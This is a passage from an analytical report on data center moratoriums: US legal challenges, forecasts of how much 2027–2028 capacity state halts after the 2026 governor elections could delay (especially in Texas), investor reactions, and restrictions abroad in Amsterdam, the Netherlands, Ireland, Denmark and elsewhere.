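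The other main argument is that a moratorium takes private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that moratoriums lasting 32 months in total were not automatically a taking. Courts instead consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the nature of the government's action. Farmland that can't become a data center for a year can still be farmed or sold. A company that has spent millions on a site, relying on an official approval, has a better claim.

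The Supreme Court suggested in *Tahoe-Sierra* that moratoriums of more than a year deserve special skepticism. Development Docket reported that Pennsylvania state senator Katie Muth planned to propose a three-year statewide halt in 2026. That halt would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than Oregon's permit hold, which lasts less than nine months. The moratorium Gina Hinojosa has promised in Texas would last until the legislature acts, so it has no fixed end date.

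A developer could also argue that federal energy law already preempts a moratorium. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1983, when it upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. Federal law controlled nuclear safety but left economic questions to the states, and the court accepted that California had acted for economic reasons. A data center moratorium based on electricity bills or water supplies should be easier to defend, since no federal agency licenses data centers.

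Even a successful takings claim usually brings money instead of a permit. A developer that mainly wants to build may do better by claiming that the agency missed a state-law deadline, because a judge could then order the agency to decide the application.

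## How much construction could state halts delay?

State halts are unlikely to delay much of the data center capacity due to open in 2027, because builders have already started most of it. They could delay more of the capacity due in 2028, probably a few gigawatts but more than ten in a bad case. Most of the uncertainty comes from Texas.

### The forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In a forecast SemiAnalysis published on November 1, two days before the election, Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW of new capacity in 2027 in their top 20 states. About three-quarters of that, roughly 25 GW, was already under construction. For 2028 they expect 62.2 GW nationwide, including about 18 GW, or close to 30%, in Texas. Work had not begun on most of the 2028 capacity.

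Bloom Energy, which sells onsite power equipment, similarly forecasts that Texas will have nearly 30% of all US data center capacity by 2028 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*).

Counts of capacity under construction vary much more. The real estate firm CBRE counted a record 7.5 GW in the first half of 2026, but it covered only eight major North American markets. Thomas counts 56.7 GW nationwide. That is more than SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027, so some of the capacity due in 2028 is probably already under construction.

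### What the election results put at risk

Barkin and colleagues examined 13 states with large data center additions planned for 2028. Ten of them were electing a governor, and nine of the 20 nominees wanted a pause on new construction. If a pause supporter won every race that had one, roughly 30 GW due in 2028 would be in states whose new governors wanted a pause. If the less restrictive candidate won every race, the figure would still be 5.7 GW, mostly because both nominees in Ohio and Oregon backed a pause.

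The results were much closer to the 30 GW case. Gina Hinojosa's victory adds Texas's 18 GW to the 5.7 GW that was at risk whoever won, for a total of about 24 GW. Georgia, where Keisha Lance Bottoms promised a pause, brings the total closer to 30 GW, but probably still a little short, because some of the nominees who wanted a pause were Republicans who lost. Ohio's share may also be at less risk than it appears, since Amy Acton's conditional moratorium would let developers build if they met her terms.

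Much larger figures circulated after the election. Thomas found 158.6 GW of planned capacity in the nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, including 88.4 GW in Texas. The analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW faced new risk, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Both figures are more than double the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028, because they include projects due later and many that will never be built.

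James Burke, the chief executive of the power producer Vistra, similarly said that speculation by developers had inflated requests to join the grid across the country, "especially in ERCOT" (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Burke has reason to reassure Vistra's investors, but Texas officials' estimates support his claim.

### When a halt delays a project

A halt delays a project only if the project still needs one of the withheld permits, and needs it before the halt ends. Suppose Texas stops issuing environmental permits from January 19 to September 1, 2027, and then issues all the waiting permits at once. Four imaginary campuses of 500 MW each would fare very differently:

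| Campus | Permit it still needs | When it needs the permit | Planned opening | Opening after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Not applicable | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| B | Air permit for turbines | October 2027 | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| C | Stormwater permit to start grading | March 2027 | April 2028 | October 2028 |
| D | Stormwater permit to start grading | March 2027 | September 2028 | March 2029 |

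The halt delays only campuses C and D, which account for 1 GW of the state's 2 GW of planned capacity. Campus C still opens in 2028, so the forecast for that year falls by 500 MW. In practice, the agency would need time to work through the backlog, which could also delay campus B.

SemiAnalysis expected local moratoriums to delay about 11% of the capacity in places that had them. If state halts had the same effect, halts covering 30 GW would delay about 3.3 GW, or 5% of the capacity the firm expects nationwide in 2028, and halts covering 24 GW would delay about 2.6 GW.

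### Why a state halt may delay more

The 11% rate is probably too low for a state halt. Many of the projects in the local audit were far enough along to have legal protection, while most of the capacity due in 2028 had not broken ground. Developers also can't avoid a state halt by moving to the next county, and a state can withhold the air permits required for onsite power.

The amount of construction delayed also depends on how long a halt lasts. Barkin and colleagues called a prolonged Texas permit freeze the biggest risk to their forecast. They estimated that a freeze from September 2026 to the end of the legislative session would last about eight months, or nearly a year if it continued until new laws took effect. Many local pauses are shorter.

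As a rough upper limit, a halt could push about 11 of the 18 GW due in Texas in 2028 into 2029. This assumes that openings are spread evenly over the year and that every campus is delayed by the full seven and a half months from January 19 to September 1. A delay that large is very unlikely, because every project would have to need a withheld permit immediately and have no slack in its schedule. Some capacity delayed from 2027 would also open in 2028 and make up part of the loss.

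Several things could keep the delay well below that limit. Hinojosa's moratorium would exempt projects under construction, according to a CNBC report cited in EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026). Agencies may also apply a halt loosely, since Baddour reported 35 permitting actions during Greg Abbott's freeze. And many projects are late anyway. Korolov wrote in August that power shortages and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were. If a campus can't get electricity until 2029, a six-month permit delay in 2027 may not set it back any further.

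### What the November permits changed

SemiAnalysis made its forecast while Abbott's permit freeze was still in force. Its short scenario assumed Texas would resume approvals around December 10. The state resumed them more than three weeks earlier, so the freeze delayed less construction than even that scenario projected.

Developers have about nine weeks after Texas resumed approving permits before Hinojosa's inauguration on January 19. Texas approved 2.9 GW of gas plants for data centers in the first few days, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas 2026). Thomas found 38 more permits pending and estimated that the state could approve another 6 to 10 GW before the inauguration.

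These approvals make a long halt less harmful to the most advanced projects, but they don't guarantee that anyone will build. Developers in Texas hold permits for 24 GW of onsite gas plants, including the 2.9 GW, but only about 3 GW is operating or under construction. The rest still needs a developer or a customer to go ahead. The data center a plant can serve is also smaller than the plant's capacity, because operators need spare generators.

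In Shackelford County, Vantage is constructing ten buildings at once for OpenAI, but the campus still needs a permit for most of its power. Its power supplier, VoltaGrid, has a permit for 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs. A second permit would replace the first and allow 2,600 MW. Before the freeze, state officials expected to issue it on December 15, and Thomas thinks it will probably be issued before Abbott leaves office.

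Nexus Data Centers is building a campus for Anthropic about an hour south of Dallas, which Thomas considers much more exposed. The campus will not connect to a utility. Anthropic's leases depend on a gas plant that could generate 1.6 GW, but Nexus has a permit for only about 490 MW, and its application for up to 5.2 GW more is pending. If a moratorium delayed approval of that application, the campus could fall about 1.1 GW short, a third of the 3.3 GW in the estimate above.

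Projects already under construction, such as the Nexus campus, may not be safe from a state halt either. If Hinojosa exempts projects that builders have started, she will have to decide whether the exemption covers a power plant that still needs its air permit. Thomas's satellite images show that SpaceX began installing temporary turbines at its Starbase campus before the state approved them in November.

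The resumption covered only environmental permits, so campuses waiting for a grid connection through Batch Zero could be late even if Hinojosa never stops a permit.

### Other estimates

The investment bank UBS estimated that possible construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Thirty percent of SemiAnalysis's forecast would be nearly 19 GW, which is noticeably lower than the 24 to 30 GW in states that may halt approvals. That range is a better comparison than the 3.3 GW of expected delay, because UBS was estimating how much capacity could be at risk.

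The investment bank Nomura agreed with SemiAnalysis that 2027 should be less affected and that projects planned for 2028 were more exposed to slow approvals.

The consultancy Capstone saw less risk in the Texas grid audit. Its *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message* argued that, apart from delaying Batch Zero, the audit posed no risk to projects whose developers answered ERCOT's questions. That is a fair reading of the audit, but it predates the election and doesn't cover the moratorium Hinojosa has promised.

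### How investors reacted

On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite stock index fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the biggest companies in the index, lost $2.5 trillion in market value. Some kinds of company fell much further than others, as the closing figures in The Straits Times show:

| Kind of company | Fall on November 5 |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia 9%, AMD 17% |
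| Neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out AI computing) | CoreWeave 10%, Nebius 15% |
| Data center operators | Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN more than 14% each |
| Largest cloud companies | Amazon and Alphabet 2.2% each, Microsoft 3.6% |
| Power companies and their suppliers | GE Vernova 7.4%, Constellation Energy 2.5% |

Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, said that after so many Democratic wins for governor, "the slowdown of the data center buildout is the real key theme". The previous day's trading provides some evidence for this. *Texas Blue Wave Could Threaten 27% Of Planned U.S. Data Center Power* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that among neoclouds, shares of the companies with the largest Texas operations fell most on the morning of November 4. IREN was down 5.9% and CoreWeave 5.4%. A general loss of faith in AI wouldn't explain this link to Texas.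 But these were early prices for a handful of volatile stocks.

Other causes clearly contributed too. Interest rates had risen in late summer, which hurt companies that borrow heavily to build, and investors were already worried about whether AI spending would pay off. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since October 6. Most of CoreWeave's loss must have come before the election, because two daily falls of about 5% and 10% can't halve a share price. The Straits Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft was also tightening its oversight of projects by Nebius, IREN and another supplier, Nscale.

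The largest cloud companies' shares held up on November 4, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), and fell only modestly the next day. These companies are among the biggest builders of data centers, so if investors had feared only halts, the shares should have fallen sharply. The companies can pay for a delay out of their profits, while a neocloud may have loans to repay before its campus earns anything. The pattern fits a mixture of the two fears, in which the election worsened an existing worry about debt.

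The size of the fall also suggests that investors were reacting to more than construction delays. At roughly $10 million per megawatt, 3.3 GW of data centers would cost about $33 billion to build, excluding chips. That is just over 1% of the value the Nasdaq 100 lost in a day. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because share prices reflect expected profits over many years, but delaying that much construction could hardly explain most of the loss.

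### What a halt costs

S&P Global notes that developers and their supporters promise jobs and tax revenue, and a halt delays both. As in Umatilla, a delay costs a town far less than losing the company. If a campus opens nine months late and then pays property tax for the same 20 years, the town loses less than 4% of the present value of that revenue, at an interest rate of 5%.

Construction workers could lose pay even if a halt only postponed their jobs. The Hood County proposal, which would employ 2,000 people at its peak, would still need them after a halt, but an electrician who is out of work in the spring can't wait until fall to be paid. Some workers would find jobs on other projects, though that would be harder if several states stopped construction at once.

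The cost of a delay depends heavily on how the developer finances the project. BloombergNEF warned in August of up to $15 billion in extra costs for 49.8 GW, or about $300 million per gigawatt. A large company can absorb that increase, which is about 3% of a typical construction bill. But Nexus has a $15 billion loan for its Texas campus. If it had borrowed the full amount at 8%, each month of delay would cost it $100 million in interest.

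Other electricity customers could also pay. Wilden reports that analysts and industry sources see a slowdown as a risk for utilities, which build lines and power plants before the data centers that need them open. If a $100 million line costs customers $8.4 million a year, seven and a half months without a data center using it would cost them about $5 million. Minimum charges like AEP Ohio's can cover part of that, but only if the contract has already started.

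### What a state gains

Supporters of a halt say its main benefit is time. Regulators can use that time to decide who pays for new power lines, and utilities can use it to add power plants before demand arrives. Both uses are worthwhile in a region as short of power plants as PJM.

Households might benefit before a halt delays any construction. PJM's auction prices reflect data centers that don't exist yet, so they could fall if a halt in Ohio led PJM to lower its forecast of demand. Prices wouldn't fall if PJM assumed that the same projects would open slightly later or in another state it serves.

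But the extra time helps the grid only if companies keep building power plants during the halt. An investor who doesn't know whether data centers will come to Ohio in 2028 may put off building a plant there, and the state could end the year as short of power as it began. A halt with a fixed end date and published rules would reduce this risk. Hinojosa's promise to wait for the legislature gives investors no date to plan around.

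A state can also use a halt to check water supplies and pollution. PBS reports that the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, has challenged New Mexico's approval of wells that would supply millions of gallons to Project Jupiter. Such a dispute is much easier to resolve before a company has spent billions on buildings. Thomas also expects the election to lead to fewer onsite gas plants, which would spare neighbors the fumes and noise.

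A halt also strengthens the state's bargaining position. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *What's Next For Data Centers After Midterm Setbacks?* expected more oversight and slower development, but also deals that could benefit local communities more. Barkin and colleagues think developers can accept most of the conditions that candidates proposed, such as paying for grid upgrades or studying water use. Amazon and Google have already begun to drop nondisclosure agreements. If companies would accept such terms anyway, a state may not need a long halt to get them.

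### Would projects move elsewhere?

Developers favor places with fewer restrictions. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, said Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore had slipped down the rankings of data center markets over two years because of local constraints. Fierce Network's *Data centers become ‘sleeper issue’ that could decide elections* reports that capacity in Texas grew by 71% in a year, about twice the worldwide rate. Dinsdale also named Indiana, Tennessee, Johor in Malaysia and Jakarta in Indonesia as fast-growing markets.

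These figures don't show how many projects moved because of a restriction, because Texas also had cheap land, plentiful gas and a generous tax exemption. But they make it plausible that a long halt in Texas would send some investment to other states and some abroad, and that the national loss would be smaller than the loss in Texas.

However, moving projects to another state would do little to keep capacity due in 2028 on schedule. Even the fastest large campuses take most of two years to go from empty land to operation, so a developer that gave up on Texas in the spring of 2027 and started again in Indiana would probably open in 2029. A company with a second site already under way could move its chips there sooner. For most others, waiting until September would be faster than starting over, unless they expected the halt to last much longer.

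## Which governments outside the United States restrict data centers, and at what level?

National governments, regulators and grid operators have imposed most of the best-known restrictions on data centers outside the United States. Ireland, Denmark and Singapore acted nationally from the start. The main exception is Amsterdam, which halted new data centers in 2019, three years before the Dutch government limited the largest ones. The city's current rules are also much stricter than the national government's.

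### The Reuters list

Reuters keeps a list of places that have frozen, restricted or banned data centers over electricity costs, water, land and the burden on neighbors. The July 14 version, carried in Aaj TV's *Where authorities are restricting data centres amid AI boom* (2026), had entries for only two places abroad, Amsterdam and Dublin. By August 19, Reuters had added Denmark and Australia, along with Texas and Pennsylvania, according to Allwork.Space's *Governments Around The World Are Putting the Brakes On New Data Centers* (2026). These are the foreign measures on the August list:

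| Place | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | City | Halted new data centers for a year in 2019; barred new ones and expansions in 2025 until at least 2030 |
| Netherlands | National government | Restricted the largest data centers to two locations in 2022 |
| Dublin | National grid operator | Effectively blocked new connections from 2021 to December 2025 |
| Denmark | National government | Drafted a bill that puts new data centers last in line for grid connections |
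| Australia | National government | Plans rules on location, power and water, with a bill due in early 2027 |

The list gives only key examples. Cullen International's *Countries around the world take different approaches to data centre development* (2026) reports that Singapore also had a de facto moratorium until recently and that China and Norway require data center operators to hold a license.

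### Amsterdam's first halt

In July 2019, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer suspended new data centers until 2020. The construction consultancy Linesight (2019) estimated that about 70% of Dutch data centers were within 31 miles of the city. According to ICT Business, the Dutch Data Center Association said it was surprised that the city had made such a drastic decision "so suddenly".

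Like many American towns, Amsterdam used the pause to write permanent rules. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable (2020), the city did not dare to stop construction completely, because months of working from home had shown how much people depended on the internet. In December 2020 the council limited growth to 67 MW a year, the lowest option it considered. It also confined new data centers to four areas and required them to make their waste heat available. Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres* reported that the city planned to put the next cluster in Almere, about 30 kilometers away.

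### The national limit on the largest campuses

Amsterdam's rules had no effect on large campuses elsewhere in the country. Microsoft and Google had already built some in Middenmeer and Groningen, in the north. In December 2021, the council of Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam, approved a very large campus for Meta. Many people in the rest of the country opposed the project.

Two months later, on February 16, 2022, the Dutch government adopted a nine-month halt on new hyperscale data centers everywhere except the municipalities of Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, according to DLA Piper (2022). Meta dropped its Zeewolde plan that year. A permanent rule that took effect on January 1, 2024, allows sites of more than 10 hectares (25 acres) and 70 MW in only two northern locations.

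Developers can sometimes avoid a size limit by dividing a project. In January 2026, Microsoft won approval for a data center split into three towers, each below the national threshold, Reuters reported. Developers could use the same tactic to avoid the bans on data centers above 25 MW that Ohio cities adopted in November, unless officials count neighboring buildings together.

The province of North Holland, which includes Amsterdam, has also restricted new data centers since February 2022, allowing them only on business parks in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon. A developer there may therefore have to satisfy three levels of government.

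### Amsterdam's present ban

By 2023 the grid in Amsterdam was full. That November, the city council prohibited data center expansions and put applications for new data centers on hold. It adopted a lasting ban on June 12, 2025 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Vaststellen van het bestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam*, 2025). A notice from the city government describes the new approach as "no, unless" (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

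The ban covers new data centers and expansions with more than 2,000 square meters of floor space (about 21,500 square feet) and a grid connection above 5 MVA, or roughly 5 MW. Clustered buildings count together, which makes Microsoft's tactic harder to use. The city judges smaller projects case by case.

The main exemption covers projects in the four approved areas whose developers applied, or began preliminary talks with the city, before December 28, 2023. Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022, has no such cutoff date. Exempt projects must still meet the city's sustainability conditions and the provincial and national rules (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026).

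The end date is less clear. The policy runs to 2030, but Computable reported in April 2025 that the city's executive wanted no new data centers through 2035. The ban is part of the city's land-use plan, so it will probably stay in force until the council changes the plan.

Amsterdam doesn't decide who gets a grid connection. The Dutch state owns TenneT, which runs the overloaded high-voltage grid, and a national regulator sets the rules for who can go first when capacity is short. The city owns about 9% of the parent company of Liander, the local grid operator, but that stake doesn't let it turn away a customer.

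But Amsterdam does control land, and it has used that power to address a grid problem. A June 2024 study found that limiting data centers could make three planned substations unnecessary, which would save about 21,000 square meters of building land, plus space for cables and safety zones. NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025) reports that the city wants to use its scarce land and grid capacity for other priorities. American towns could make the same argument for limiting data centers.

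### What happened to construction in the Netherlands

The 2019 halt didn't immediately slow construction. The total floor area of Dutch data centers, about 71% of it in the Amsterdam region, grew by 13% in 2019 and 14% in 2020, according to industry figures in the city's policy document. This was most likely because developers were finishing projects they had already started, much as American developers will in 2027.

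Growth then slowed every year, to about 4% in 2023. The city's cap probably contributed, but so did the crowded grid and the national limit, and the figures don't show how much each slowed growth.

The consultancy Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection* puts planned data center capacity at 250 MW in Amsterdam, compared with 1.3 GW in London and 1.2 GW in Frankfurt. It attributes the difference to Amsterdam's moratorium, though a full grid would also have kept planned capacity low. But in July 2026, Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* reported that Equinix was building its tenth and eleventh Amsterdam data centers, which must be either exempt from the moratorium or outside the city limits.

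### Ireland's freeze on connections

Ireland's first restrictions on data centers came from national bodies. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to consider a data center's location, and whether it could generate its own power or cut its demand, before offering it a connection. EirGrid, the state-owned operator of the national grid, then effectively stopped new data center connections around Dublin. Reuters attributes the freeze to EirGrid, and Today in the Markets, a financial news site, attributes it to the regulator, but both were involved.

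Irish councils can refuse planning permission for a data center. Local authorities in Dublin turned down projects by Vantage, EdgeConneX and Equinix in 2023. But developers can appeal refusals to a national planning board, and councils have little freedom to impose a general ban. When South Dublin County Council voted for a ban in 2022, a national minister ordered it to remove the ban from its development plan.

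The freeze stopped new connections, but data centers' electricity use kept growing because companies could add servers at sites that already had contracts. Data centers used 14% of Ireland's electricity in 2021, according to SpaceWar's *How the tide turned on data centers in Europe*, and 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. The International Energy Agency had forecast 32% for 2026. That now looks too high, because the share would have to rise almost twice as fast as it did from 2021 to 2024.

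The regulator ended the freeze in December 2025. A new data center must now provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its demand. Over several years, it must also cover 80% of its annual electricity use with power from new renewable projects in Ireland. Reuters lists the restriction as "lifted", but developers that can't pay for their own generation or storage are little better off than before.

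The Irish policy goes further than AEP Ohio's tariff because it also addresses a shortage of power plants. But many of the new plants will probably burn gas, which could bother neighbors as Vantage's turbines do in Loudoun County. The policy is a year old, so there is little evidence yet of how many developers will accept its terms.

### Denmark and Australia

Denmark is also using access to the grid to control data centers. By August 2026, its government had introduced a bill that would give households, healthcare, industry, transport and renewable energy projects priority over new data centers for grid access. Parties with 80% of the seats in parliament backed it. Blackridge Research reports that Denmark had paused grid connections earlier in the year. A Danish town could approve a data center that then waits years for power.

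Australia is at an earlier stage. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has announced an Office of AI, which would develop rules on where large data centers can go and how much power and water they can use. Australian states now control most planning decisions, so national rules on location would give some of that control to the federal government.

### Governments that want more data centers

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began easing the halt in 2022. In 2023 it selected only four projects, totaling about 80 MW. Some of the construction in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, probably would have gone to Singapore without the restrictions, although Johor also has cheaper land.

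Euronews' *What is the EU doing to regulate data centre expansion?* (2026) reports that the European Union plans to triple its data center capacity within seven years. EU law already requires data centers of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy and water use, a much lower threshold than in most American rules. But national and local authorities decide on building permits and grid connections, so the EU can't reach its target without them.

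India is encouraging data center construction without national standards, according to *The New York lesson* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion article that urges the country to regulate the industry as it grows. *Data center battles marking politics worldwide* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that farmers in the state of Andhra Pradesh have complained of being pushed aside for technology projects.

Public opposition could slow these plans. Euronews' *Europe’s data centre boom faces growing backlash from local communities* (2026) describes protests from Ireland to Finland. The consultancy STL Partners estimates that opposition has delayed or canceled about $42 billion of data center investment in Europe, compared with $77 billion in the United States, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026).

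### Did control move upward abroad?

In the Netherlands, control moved from local to national government, but only for the largest campuses. The city of Amsterdam kept its power over smaller data centers and used it to impose a stricter ban after the national government had acted. Ireland, Denmark and Singapore already controlled new connections or approvals at the national level.

The News International reports that resistance in Europe is shifting from local councils to courts, regulators and parliaments. In June 2026, however, 40 mayors endorsed a pact on how cities should build and run data centers, after the mayors of Phoenix and Melbourne had raised concerns about power, water and land. *40 mayors worldwide endorse a pact to shape data center development* (McDermott and Delgado, 2026) reports that the network of cities behind the pact has about 1,700 data centers.

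Grid shortages explain much of the pattern, particularly in Ireland and Denmark, where national bodies run the transmission system and could respond directly. *Power and Place*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists crowded grids and long connection queues among the factors that decide whether European projects go ahead. Land mattered about as much in Amsterdam, where the city needs space for housing. The Dutch national limit followed a dispute over a single enormous campus, so grid shortages don't fully explain it either.

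Texas is the closest American parallel to Ireland. ERCOT's grid lies entirely within the state, so Governor Greg Abbott could pause new connections through state bodies, much as Ireland's regulator and grid operator did around Dublin. The governor of Ohio couldn't pause connections to PJM's grid, because PJM operates under federal rules. Private companies own many American utilities, while the Irish, Danish and Dutch states own their national transmission operators.

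The Dutch government can also write rules that every municipality must follow in its land-use plan, and an Irish minister can order a council to change its plan. In the United States, state legislatures have that kind of power over towns, so in this respect the Netherlands, with about 18 million people, is more like New York State than like the United States. A Dutch city acted before the national government did, just as American towns acted before their states.

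Data center projects are also much larger in the United States. All of Amsterdam's planned data centers would fit on one large American campus. Amsterdam could direct the next ones to a city 30 kilometers away, but few places could take the projects that a long halt in Texas might displace.
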